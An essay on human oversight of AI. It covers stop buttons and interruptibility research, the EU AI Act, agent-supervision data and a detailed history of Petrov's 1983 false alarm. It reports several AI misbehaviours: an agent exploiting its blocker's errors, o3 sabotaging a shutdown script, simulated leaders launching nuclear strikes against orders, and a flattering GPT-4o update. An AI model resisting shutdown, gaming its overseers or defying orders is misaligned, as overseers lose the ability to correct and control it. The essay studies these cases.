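In Road Runner, a player can collect extra points by dying and repeating the first level. The program could therefore score more by dying repeatedly, and it found situations in which the blocker made errors.

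The method depends mainly on the person recognising disasters before they happen and seeing enough of them for the blocker to learn from. That takes a very long time when disasters are rare. Suppose the blocker needs 1,000 examples, one action in 10,000 is disastrous, and the person needs a second to check each action. The person would have to watch for ten million seconds, or eight hours every day for almost a year. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version would not scale to harder environments for this reason.

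Frequent interruptions can also teach a machine to avoid work its owners want done. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. Suppose fetching earns 10 points a day and sorting earns 6, but on half the days it rains and the staff carry the robot back in before it has earned anything. Fetching then averages 5 points a day, so a robot that learns from the points it actually earned will stay indoors, although its owners would prefer it to fetch boxes on dry days.

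Orseau and Armstrong proved that some learning methods avoid this. Q-learning, for instance, rates an action by the best that could follow it, not by what the staff made the robot do next, so it still values outdoor work at 10 points. Sarsa, a related method, learns from what did follow, so it needs a small change. The main condition is that the robot still gets to try every action often enough, so the staff can't interrupt it every time from the beginning. The proof doesn't cover whether anyone will notice that an interruption is necessary.

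*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines when a robot has reason to leave its off switch enabled. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. For example, a robot deciding whether to book a flight might estimate a 60% chance that its owner wants it. A wanted booking gains 10 points and an unwanted one loses 10.

Booking at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the owner stops it only when the booking is unwanted, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. More generally, if *U* is the value of the action to the person, waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is at least as much as either 0 or the average of *U*.

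This result assumes that the robot is uncertain and the person decides well. If the owner chooses wrongly in a share *e* of cases, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than booking at once only if *e* is below 40%. A robot that is 99% sure gains by waiting only if the owner is wrong less than 1% of the time. In this example, the robot should defer only if the owner's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. That is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, but dangerous if it isn't. Ryan Carey pointed out in 2018 that a mistake in the robot's program could make it confident of the wrong goal and so remove its reason to obey.

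Systems in use may meet none of these conditions. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

### Stop buttons in law and in practice

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), and disregard or reverse its output. The overseer must also be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

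The words "safe state" matter because stopping can itself be dangerous, as it would be for a car on a motorway or a rocket during its climb. The stop function amounts to a veto, and the article sets no minimum time for the overseer to use it. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, Article 14 requires something closer to consent. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

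These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of how they are used, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. *The National Law Review* reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

People already have something like a stop button when they use AI agents. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic looked at how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.)

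Experienced users thus seem to move from approving each step in advance to vetoing the ones they object to. The rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean they supervise more closely, since somebody who approves every step can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. Many interruptions probably just add information or change the task. The figures also don't show how many harmful actions went through unnoticed, which one would need to know to judge how well the veto works.

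### Does a learning loop give oversight?

Some current definitions of "human in the loop" do not distinguish the person who labels data from the person who can stop the machine. According to Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, people in such systems "may provide guidance, correct errors, or make final decisions". IEEE's definition also covers both people who help train a model and people who review it in operation.

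Wilson and colleagues object to this in their 2026 paper. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes a system sound safe by mentioning a person. They argue that most decision systems aren't control loops because they lack a return path. For example, a program that recommends refusing an applicant based on their records doesn't routinely send the outcome back to the source of those records.

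They accept that interactive machine learning has a real loop, in which a person corrects the program and the program improves. But the loop is meant to make the program more accurate, not to provide oversight. Most systems that make decisions about people use models that are no longer being trained, so pointing to the people who helped train such a system is a misleading way to reassure the public about it.

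An example from aviation research suggests that the confusion is real. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023), written for the German Aerospace Center, covers tools for pilots and air traffic controllers. It defines human in the loop as "a set of human oversight mechanisms" and includes data collection and training among the stages where these mechanisms apply. One of its examples is a project that used controllers' own solutions to train a program that suggests how to keep aircraft apart. This may well improve the suggestions and make controllers more willing to accept them, but a controller who receives a bad suggestion still needs to be able to reject it.

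The basic argument holds in simple cases. A radiologist who only labels scans for training, like the people who train a spam filter, can't stop the finished program from missing a particular tumour. But if a radiologist reads each scan before the report goes out, they can catch the mistake, whether or not the program learns from the corrections.

A learning loop can also provide oversight. In Saunders's experiment, the same decision both blocked an action and trained the blocker. The person had real control for about four hours, because each decision took effect before the action did. The blocker then took over, and it only imitated the person's judgement. Similarly, when a user clicks "approve" for an agent, the click may help train the next model, but it counts as oversight only because the agent waits for it.

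Companies have trained widely used chatbots on human preferences for years, and they use feedback from ordinary users to train later versions. This training takes place before each release, but the cycle repeats, and it affects what the chatbots will and won't do. Wilson and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that interactive learning systems are nowhere near use in consequential settings.

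Some decision systems also get feedback slowly. A lender finds out which borrowers repay and can retrain its program, although it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Rahwan counts even programmers who revise a system over several years as part of a loop, and argues that a person in the loop can serve as someone to hold accountable. OpenAI exercised this slow kind of control when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. Such control can protect later users, but it comes too late for anyone the system has already harmed.

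Wilson and colleagues recommend asking two questions about any claim of a human in the loop. The first is whether the person takes part in training or in decisions. The second, if the person takes part in decisions, is what evidence shows that the person makes a difference. DiNapoli reaches a related conclusion about military AI, that the Pentagon should stop judging systems by where a person stands in relation to the loop and ask how much control people keep.

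The wording can also have legal consequences. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an organisation may benefit from adding a person who changes nothing. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even when the lender's employee formally makes the decision.

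## What happened at Serpukhov-15 on 26 September 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a command centre about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow, on the night of 25 to 26 September 1983. During his shift, the centre's computer reported that the United States had launched missiles. Petrov correctly judged the report to be false.

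Most other details of the night come from accounts given years later. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that there are almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents, which leaves memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

Three officers who served in the warning system at the time have described the alarm. Petrov gave many interviews, above all to the American journalist David Hoffman. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence and space-defence troops, wrote a memoir. Pozdeev's *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility", 2019) prints Votintsev's recollections beside those of Nikolai Sobinov, who commanded the unit at Serpukhov-15. Neither Votintsev nor Sobinov was in the control room when the siren sounded. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical article from a Moscow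 think tank, relies on letters from a fourth officer, the retired general Vasily Lata.

### How Oko detected a missile

Oko, Russian for "eye", was a set of satellites that watched the American missile fields for the hot exhaust of a launch. Sunlight reflected from clouds and the ground can look much like that exhaust from above, so the satellites viewed the fields at a grazing angle, across the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would soon stand out against black space.

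The designers probably also used a filter. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, believe that the sensors detected infrared light at a wavelength of 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. Hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust glow strongly at these wavelengths, while the same gases in cold air absorb them. Sunlight reflected from near the ground crosses a long stretch of that air, so most of it never reaches the satellite. The air also absorbs the missile's own light at first, so a satellite would not see the missile until it had climbed 10 to 15 kilometres at the shorter wavelength, or 30 to 40 at the longer one. The designers accepted missing the first minute or so of the flight in return for fewer false alarms.

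In a 2002 history of the warning system, Podvig describes elongated orbits that took each satellite from about 600 kilometres above the Earth to about 39,700. Forden and colleagues put the highest point at 32,000 kilometres, but a satellite on that orbit would circle the Earth in less than ten hours, not the twelve they give. Each satellite had the right view for about six hours a day, so the system needed at least four for continuous coverage. It had seven in September 1983. Forden and colleagues say nine, which is the number the designers planned for and the Soviet Union first reached in 1987. Seven satellites gave 42 hours of viewing in every 24, so on average between one and two were in position at any moment.

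A satellite sent its data straight to Serpukhov-15, where a computer looked for flashes that resembled a launch and raised the alarm automatically. As an additional check, operators watched screens showing a wide-angle picture in infrared and visible light from smaller telescopes on the satellite.

Ground radars could confirm a launch only later. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars gave about 15 minutes' warning before impact and the satellites perhaps 30, so for roughly the first 15 minutes after a launch, the fact that the radars had detected nothing was not evidence of a false alarm. The Soviet Union also had over-the-horizon radar, which bounces its signal off the upper atmosphere and can detect a launch much earlier. One such radar in the Far East went on duty in June 1982, but Votintsev wrote that it could reliably detect American launches only when the atmosphere was favourable.

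Serpukhov-15 reported to the command post of the early-warning army. That post reported to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, which reported to the General Staff.

The people who ran Oko had good reason to distrust it. Of the first 13 satellites, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 blew up this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The software also had to ignore aircraft taking off on afterburners. According to Votintsev, the satellites detected thousands of these every day.

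### Sunlight on high clouds

The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit above northern Europe. In the accepted explanation of the alarm, Forden and colleagues suggest that there were scattered high clouds over Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field. Such clouds are above most of the air that would normally absorb reflected sunlight. Clouds usually scatter light in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors and sent the sensor many times more light than its designers had expected. As different clouds reflected sunlight towards the sensor, the computer counted one launch after another.

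Forden and colleagues call this a "guess", but it is a good one, and it fits what the Soviet Union did next. In 1984 it placed a warning satellite in geostationary orbit, which keeps a satellite over one spot on the equator. A second satellite then always had a view of the missile fields from a different angle. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that September 1983 may have been the first such alignment since Oko became operational.

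The clouds can't have been a perfect mirror, though. Midnight in Moscow was two in the afternoon in Montana, where the sun stood about 40 degrees above the horizon. According to Podvig's history, a satellite could watch the missile field only when it was within about 12 degrees of the horizon, as seen from the field. Level clouds acting as a mirror would have reflected the sunlight upwards at about 40 degrees, well above Cosmos 1382. Tilted ice crystals or ordinary scattering could still have sent some light towards it. Nobody seems to have published the satellite's data, which could settle the question.

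Soviet sources agree that sunlight and software caused the false alarm, and they do not mention clouds. A high-level commission reportedly found that the program had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Votintsev blamed a program that was not ready for "heightened solar activity", which may be a loose phrase for the same lighting problem or may refer to solar flares.

Yevgeny Gavrilin, who represented the Defence Ministry's weapons buyers on a commission investigating a serious false alarm, gives another cause in Pozdeev's book. He argued that the satellite's view had crossed the line between day and night, and the sudden light dazzled the sensor. Gavrilin is quite possibly describing another alarm, since that line was far from Montana at the time of Petrov's. He also gives no date, names a different chairman, and recalls that Oko's general designer, Anatoly Savin, was away on leave,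 whereas Sobinov says that Savin came to Serpukhov-15.

### The alarm and Petrov's answer

Petrov remembered sitting still for a few seconds, "staring at the big, back-lit, red screen" with "LAUNCH" on it (quoted in Intel Today's *On This Day*, 2025). He told the BBC in 2013 that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The system reported more launches within minutes, and the computer changed its warning to "missile attack".

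Some parts of the sequence have much better support than others.

| What happened | How well supported |
|---|---|
| The computer reported a launch shortly after midnight on 26 September | Agreed, except that Votintsev dates the alarm to July |
| It then reported more launches | Agreed |
| It reported five in all | Petrov's figure; Sobinov mentions launches of single missiles, Votintsev a mass launch |
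| It rated the alert as highly reliable | Petrov alone |
| The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault | Podvig, probably relying on Petrov |
| The operators' picture showed no missile | Podvig accepts this; Petrov's accounts of its importance differ |
| Petrov reported that the alarm was false | Petrov, Sobinov and Podvig agree; Votintsev writes that he stopped the data from going out |
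| The alarm had already gone up the chain of command | Disputed |
| Petrov thought the odds were even | Petrov alone |

Podvig lists three of the reasons Petrov gave for his judgement: a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year, an American attack would not consist of a few missiles, and the new system was known to raise false alarms. Shipler (2022) quotes the best-known version of the second reason, which Petrov gave to Hoffman: "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". Shipler adds that Soviet radar detected nothing, that Petrov had "a funny feeling in my gut", and that he put the odds at 50-50 before deciding that the alarm was false.

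Petrov may have arrived at some of these reasons after he made the decision. PIR Center quotes a TASS article in which Petrov says that he called his superiors two minutes after the alarm and told them the computer had failed. The radars could not have detected a missile for at least another ten minutes, so the lack of radar confirmation can't have influenced that call. The computer may not have reported all five launches by then either, because Podvig places the later ones a few minutes after the first, though Petrov could have reasoned that nobody starts a war with one missile. Physics Today gives an account that fits the timing better, in which Petrov had a hunch about the first launch and kept to it when the computer reported four more, and the radar evidence came minutes later.

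The 50-50 estimate is odd, because Petrov reported without qualification that the alarm was false. If he really thought the odds were even, he must have chosen partly by considering which mistake would be worse. But he gave the figure many years later, and it may describe how frightened he was.

Votintsev's account supports one of Petrov's reasons. He describes Petrov as an engineer and the deputy head of the department responsible for Oko's combat algorithms and programs. Petrov therefore knew the software whose warning he was rejecting, and an officer without that background might have found the "highest" rating harder to ignore.

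### Did he hold the alarm back?

In the popular version, Petrov stopped the warning from going any further. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, writes that it was Petrov's job to alert his superiors, which suggests that they would have heard nothing if he had not told them. Votintsev supports this version, writing that Petrov assessed the situation instantly and did not let the false information go out to the warning system's command post.

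Sobinov contradicts Votintsev on this point, saying that Serpukhov-15 did send that command post information about launches from the United States and that Petrov then reported it was false. Podvig writes that the computer transmitted the alarm automatically, apparently all the way to the General Staff, and that Petrov's assessment followed it up the chain. Forden and colleagues had already suspected this in 2000, because Petrov recalled that the General Staff seemed to be calling him for more information. They also wrote that Petrov "took no action", which is hard to reconcile with the report that everyone else describes, unless they meant action against the United States.

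Sobinov is probably the better witness. He commanded the unit, came to the command post that night and briefed Votintsev when he arrived. He also admits that his unit sent out false data, which reflects badly on it. Votintsev heard about the alarm from others and gives the wrong month. He may have condensed the story, since Petrov's report helped keep the alarm from becoming a confirmed warning. Still, no log of the messages is public, and Podvig hedges with "it appears".

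Petrov's role depends on whether the computer had already sent the warning to his superiors. If it had, he could only advise them not to believe it. Otherwise he could hold it back, and they would learn of an attack only with his consent.

Accounts also disagree about whether Petrov was supposed to judge the alarm. The PIR Center article argues that the duty officer only had to pass the signal on, and that analysing it was the job of the main warning centre, which could compare it with other sensors. Forden and colleagues write that Petrov's centre existed to validate the satellites' warnings. Sobinov told Votintsev that Petrov and his crew had acted correctly and according to their instructions. If Sobinov was right, Petrov did not break the rules by reporting a false alarm, though many retellings imply that he did.

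### Was Oko in full service?

Lata wrote to PIR Center that Oko had only just been commissioned, was still in "pilot operation" and was "not introduced into the control loop". The last phrase seems to mean that its alarms did not yet feed into the system leaders would use to order a launch. He added that the officers on duty had no experience with the new equipment and that the alarm took them completely by surprise.

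Podvig writes that Oko was formally accepted into service in December 1982. Votintsev wrote that it went on combat duty in reduced form in 1978 and in full in 1982, although its performance still "left much to be desired". Forden and colleagues say that the Soviet Union connected it to the command system in 1983. These sources outweigh a letter written 36 years after the alarm. If Oko had been outside the system altogether, it would also be hard to explain why the defence minister ordered a high-level inquiry into its mistake.

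But Lata may be right that officers in practice still treated the system as being on trial, even if it was formally in service. Podvig reports that false alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly and that operators widely considered the system unreliable.

### The operators at the screens

Petrov's accounts of the optical operators are hard to reconcile. According to PIR Center, he said in some interviews that he was forbidden to use what they told him, and in others that their failure to see a missile helped him decide. A later film shows him waiting for their report until the last moment.

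Sobinov writes that Petrov took his crew's reports into account, but does not specify the optical operators. Podvig writes that the visual check did not confirm the launches, and mentions this immediately before Petrov's report that the alarm was false. Building the optical channel would also have been pointless if nobody could act on what it showed. The rules may have treated the optical channel as a supplement that could not overrule the computer by itself, in which case both of Petrov's versions would be partly true.

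Petrov also described a red button under a sealed metal cap, which he said was not connected to anything. In the same article, Lata says that Serpukhov-15 never had one. Nobody else seems to have confirmed Petrov's memory, but an unconnected button would not have affected what happened.

### Why one account says July

Votintsev's memoir dates the false alarm to July 1983, and a semi-official history of the missile-defence forces gives the same month. Sobinov dates it to the night of 25 to 26 September and remembers it as the first time he met Votintsev after becoming the unit's commander. The September date also fits the explanation involving the equinox.

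Votintsev and Sobinov are probably describing the same alarm, since both name Petrov as the duty officer and describe the same kind of mistake. Pozdeev's book also treats the two accounts as describing one event, and prints Sobinov's recollections directly after Votintsev's paragraph. The simplest explanation is that Votintsev misremembered the month and the other history either copied him or made the same mistake.

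### The inquiry and Petrov's departure

Votintsev reached Serpukhov-15 soon after the alarm. Sobinov recalls that Votintsev listened, asked about some details and reproached nobody, and later called Petrov's actions competent. General Valentin Varennikov of the General Staff led the commission, with Votintsev and Savin as deputies. According to Votintsev, when Varennikov presented its findings, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, accepted them without asking questions or punishing anyone.

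Petrov remembered the aftermath as much less friendly. He believed that the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the satellite system had entered service too early, with flaws. Neither Votintsev nor Sobinov describes anything like this, but both had reasons to present the inquiry as fair. Gavrilin's account of a different alarm shows how a crew could be blamed in such an inquiry. He writes that for three days and nights the commander's side blamed the people who had designed and ordered the equipment, while the designers blamed the officers who operated it.

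Petrov later gave different reasons for leaving the service: his wife's poor health, a reprimand for not filling in the log, and the search for a scapegoat. The PIR Center article treats the changes as a sign that he was embellishing, but he may have had several reasons and mentioned a different one each time.

The article says the army discharged him for disclosing the events of that night without permission, but it cites no source. It also says that the incident and Petrov's part in it first became public in 1993, through Votintsev, while most accounts say Petrov had left the military by the mid-1980s. He would have had to leak the story privately years before anyone published it, and the article mentions no such leak. Its explanation is therefore weaker than Petrov's own, though his are also uncertain.

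### How the story became public

The Soviet Union kept the alarm secret, and someone other than Petrov revealed it. Votintsev described it in 1993 in "Unknown Troops of a Vanished Superpower", a series for the Russian *Military-Historical Journal*. That year the newspaper *Sovershenno sekretno* ("Top Secret") also published an article by Dmitry Likhanov about the night of 25 to 26 September.

Hoffman brought the story to a large audience outside Russia with a report in *The Washington Post* in February 1999. A year later Forden and colleagues added the technical explanation in a magazine for engineers. Hoffman interviewed Petrov again in January 2006 for *The Dead Hand*, published in 2009. Petrov received an award from the Association of World Citizens in 2006 and the Dresden Prize in 2013. The documentary drama *The Man Who Saved the World*, in which he appears as himself, came out in 2014,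 though the PIR Center article dates it to 2004. He died in May 2017, and the press did not notice for months.

Most of the retellings therefore go back to Petrov, often through Hoffman. Podvig's reconstruction is the most careful, but it too cites Hoffman's book and his 2006 interview for the sequence of alarms and Petrov's reasons. Sobinov's recollections are valuable because they come from someone other than Petrov, though Pozdeev's book appeared in 2019, when Petrov was already famous. Sobinov plainly resented that fame and called the attention a political speculation meant to play up a Russian military threat.

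The PIR Center article makes a similar accusation, describing the coverage as "very efficient propaganda". The article, written by a graduate of the centre's internship programme, relies on Lata for the claims that Oko was on trial, that its crews were inexperienced and that there was no red button. These claims come from letters dated 4 February 2020, and nothing in the article places Lata at Serpukhov-15 in 1983. Its strongest point is that a duty officer could not launch missiles or decide whether anybody else should. Podvig reaches the same conclusion from his own study of the Soviet command system, so this point doesn't depend on Lata.

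The comparison of Petrov's interviews is also useful because it shows which details changed. But two of the articles it quotes appeared after Petrov's death, on anniversaries of the alarm in September 2018 and September 2019. His words in them must come from older interviews, so editors, rather than Petrov, may have introduced some of the inconsistencies.

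## The argument drawn from Petrov, premise by premise

Writers on artificial intelligence usually tell a short version of Petrov's case, in which a computer reported an attack, a man did not believe it, and there was no war. They draw two nearly opposite lessons from it.

One argument drawn from Petrov is that machines should not replace people in posts like his. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, of the Center for AI Safety, make it in their 2023 survey *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They write that a Soviet counterstrike would have been likely if Petrov had passed the warning on, and that with an AI in control the false alarm could have started a nuclear war. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, present Petrov as a prominent example of how human control "was necessary to avoid worldwide nuclear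 war". They call his judgement an act of disobedience and ask whether a military AI system could leave room for one. They doubt that anyone should build a weapon that is too dangerous to allow disobedience.

Vladimir Putin told Petrov's story on 1 October 2026 at the Valdai Discussion Club, a yearly foreign-policy forum. According to the state news site Vesti (2026), he said that "any algorithm" would have taken the signal as clear grounds for a retaliatory strike, but an experienced officer suspected a fault. Life.ru (2026) quotes him as saying that people can't match a machine's speed, but that they have intuition and can make decisions that aren't obvious and turn out to be the only right ones.

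The other lesson is that Petrov was an exception, so nobody should count on the next person to act as he did. In their Carnegie Council article, Leins and Kaspersen credit him with "the power to override the system" and doubt that anybody has such power today. They argue that no single person can understand all the sensors, data and code in a modern system, that remote links add delay, and that people lose the skill to question a system as automation spreads.

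Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, supposes that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear weapons are picturing someone like Petrov. He contrasts this picture with a CNN report from September 2026. During the war with Iran, an American analyst using AI wrongly identified the cargo of a Chinese ship as parts for a nuclear weapons program. The U.S. military prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. People made the decisions in this case, but they relied on false information.

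The argument for keeping people in the loop can be set out like this:

1. The machine was wrong.
2. Petrov could stop the process.
3. He used knowledge that the machine lacked.
4. Without him, missiles would have flown.
5. So people should stay in loops of this kind.

Nobody disputes that the machine was wrong, but the error came from one computer program's interpretation of data from one kind of sensor. The radars, which were also machines, never showed a missile. The case is therefore also an argument for independent sensors. *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (Kania, 2018) recommends that any warning system that uses AI include several separate ways of checking the facts.

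### Could Petrov stop anything?

A person in a loop may work the controls, give or refuse consent, hold a veto, or teach a learning program. On the best evidence, Petrov had none of these roles, because the alarm had already left Serpukhov-15 when he reported that it was false. He couldn't call it back, and his superiors could disbelieve him. He advised the officers who would advise the country's leaders, and only the leaders could consent to a launch.

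Suppose Petrov had fainted at his desk. The missiles would have stayed in their silos if launching them had required his consent, but would have flown if he had held a veto instead. In practice, the alarm would probably have stayed on his superiors' displays without any comment from Serpukhov-15, and somebody would have telephoned to ask why.

If Votintsev is right that Petrov kept the data from going out, Petrov had the power of consent over the warning but not over the missiles.

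"Override" is therefore too strong a word for what Petrov could do. The military television channel Zvezda (2026), paraphrasing Putin, goes further and supposes that somebody in Petrov's place might have believed the system and ordered a launch. No duty officer at Serpukhov-15 could have given that order.

The word "disobedience" is doubtful too, because Petrov's commander said that Petrov had followed his instructions. If the commander was right, the answer to Fujimoto and Benz's question is less dramatic than they suggest, and an organisation that wants its officers to doubt a machine can make that part of their job.

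An adviser can still make a large difference. A general who sees a report of a missile attack, and then hears from an engineer on the spot that it is false, has good reason to wait. But unlike a stop button, an adviser depends on someone higher up being willing to listen.

### What Petrov knew

Petrov's best-known reason was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives an idea of how strong that reason was:

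odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the attack is real ÷ chance of the evidence if the alarm is false)

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that, before anyone counts the missiles, the odds that an alarm is real are 0.03, meaning three real attacks for every 100 false alarms. Suppose also that 1% of real attacks would show up as about five missiles, and that half of all false alarms would. The ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02, so the new odds are

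0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006.

About one such alarm in 1,700 would be real. The true proportion is probably even lower, because the starting odds of 0.03 were high. If Oko raised ten serious false alarms a year, those odds would imply an American attack roughly every three years.

Other evidence changes the odds of an attack in the same way. If the operators' screens would have been blank in 20% of real attacks and in 80% of false alarms, a blank screen multiplies the odds by 0.25, and they fall to 0.00015. Radar silence two minutes after the alarm leaves the odds unchanged, because the radars would have been silent at that point whether or not the attack was real.

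Multiplying like this is safe only if the pieces of evidence don't share a cause. A satellite in a bad position might miss most of the missiles in a real attack and also give the operators a poor picture. Counting the low missile count and the blank screen as separate reasons for doubt would then make the alarm look safer to ignore than it was.

The formula also makes Petrov's "50-50" harder to explain. Even odds are odds of 1, so to reach them after multiplying by 0.02, he would have had to start at 50 to 1 in favour of an attack, or about 98% sure of it. That hardly fits his belief that a surprise attack was unlikely. Either the number of missiles influenced him much less than he later said, or he did not mean "50-50" as a literal estimate of the odds.

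A computer could easily have done this sum without any information about sunlight or clouds. Oko's software even took some account of the number of launches, but in the opposite direction, changing its warning from a launch to a missile attack as more of them appeared.

That rule is sensible if each detection is a separate piece of evidence. If a single false detection has one chance in 100, five independent ones have one chance in ten billion. But if the same sunlight causes all five, the last four add almost no evidence, and the chance stays close to one in 100. Nobody seems to have published how the computer arrived at its "highest" reliability rating, so it's only a guess that the program made this mistake.

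Putin's claim about "any algorithm" is therefore false. An algorithm with one more rule, to mark any attack of fewer than 50 missiles as doubtful, would have marked this one as doubtful. Petrov did have knowledge that was not in the machine's program, but a programmer could have included his best-known reason.

It is much less clear whether anyone would have written that rule in advance. Petrov said he had learned to expect an all-out American strike, so the programmers could have known this too. But a programmer who added the rule might be blamed if five real missiles ever arrived, while leaving it out risked only a false alarm that officers further up would probably catch. Podvig also mentions that Oko's designers were especially proud that computers made the assessment instead of people, so they may not have felt much need for a check on it.

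The rule also looks obvious today partly because the false alarm happened to show five missiles. Before 1983, the designers would have had to pick that pattern out of a long list of other odd ones, such as missiles from only one base or an attack during a summit meeting. Slemon's question about Khrushchev in 1960 is an even better example. A check on the Soviet leader's whereabouts would have been easy to program, but it is hard to imagine that anyone would have put his travel plans into a radar computer.

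A more defensible version of the claim is that a person has very broad knowledge and can notice an oddity that nobody listed beforehand. This was a large advantage over the software of 1983, but it is a smaller one over current AI models, which know a lot about politics and war and can reason about unfamiliar situations. It would be hard to test these models fairly on Petrov's own alarm because their training data contains many retellings of it.

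A model that knows better may still fail to show restraint. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, all five models tested showed some escalation, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. Those models are now well out of date, and they were choosing what a country should do, which is a different task from judging whether a sensor is right. The results are a reason not to give such a model authority to launch, but they provide little evidence about whether it could have spotted Petrov's false alarm.

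### Would missiles have flown?

Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, thinks the popular story is wrong to assume that the Soviet Union would have fired as soon as its sensors reported an attack. He argues that people assume this because they suppose Soviet forces worked like American forces, which could launch on warning.

In his account, the Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb a nuclear attack and strike back with whatever survived. He thinks its geography ruled out launch on warning even with both satellites and radars. A warning could lead the General Staff and the political leaders to issue a preliminary command, which enabled the missile forces to retaliate but did not launch anything.

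In the 1980s the Soviet Union was also preparing for what Podvig calls "launch under attack". Even a well-coordinated strike can't hit every target at once, so some missiles could be launched while others were being destroyed. According to Podvig, both plans required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before the country launched any missiles. A false alarm would then have been exposed when no explosions followed.

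The alarm also had to get past at least three command posts above Petrov. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised it as false. Those posts would soon have had the radar evidence that Petrov lacked when he made his report.

Other specialists are more pessimistic. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied both countries' command systems, described the Soviet system of 1983 as geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly. Relations between the two countries were very poor that autumn. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, and some Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike. Frightened leaders who believe that missiles will land in ten minutes may not keep to a plan to wait for explosions before retaliating.

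The preliminary command could have been dangerous too. American intelligence might have noticed Soviet missile forces getting ready and raised the American alert level. Soviet intelligence might then have taken that as confirmation. Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the alarm, and he points out that Petrov didn't know either.

On balance, Podvig's case is stronger because he describes specific procedures, while the opposing case relies mostly on the mood of the time. Petrov's report was probably not the only thing that prevented a nuclear war, but the argument for human judgement doesn't depend on a claim that strong.

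Suppose Petrov had confirmed the alarm. Using invented numbers again, say there was a one in five chance that every command post above him would have believed it and, if they did, a one in 20 chance that the leaders would have fired without waiting for an explosion. The risk of war would have been 1%. If that war would have killed 100 million people, removing the risk saved a million lives on average. Petrov's call could therefore have been very valuable even though there was a 99% chance that no war would have happened without it.

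The same distinction applies to the claims about AI. If a machine in Petrov's position had accepted the alarm, his superiors would only have had a warning that nobody at Serpukhov-15 had contradicted. To start a war by itself, the machine would also have needed the authority to launch. Hendrycks and his co-authors write of an AI "in control", which presumably includes that authority. If so, their warning is reasonable, but it is mainly about who may order a launch, which was never Petrov's decision.

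The popular assumption may fit today's Russia better than the Soviet Union of 1983. Russia's published policy on nuclear deterrence, issued in 2020 and revised in 2024, allows it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable information that ballistic missiles have been launched against it. The policy doesn't require an explosion first. At Valdai, Putin used the term *otvetno-vstrechny udar*, which Podvig translates as "launch under attack".

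### If the five missiles had been real

If the United States really had fired five missiles that night, perhaps to destroy the Soviet command posts before a larger attack, Petrov would have seen the same screen, reasoned in the same way and reported a false alarm. He would have been wrong, though his judgement would have been no worse. On the invented numbers above, someone who reasons as he did makes this mistake about once in every 1,700 such alarms.

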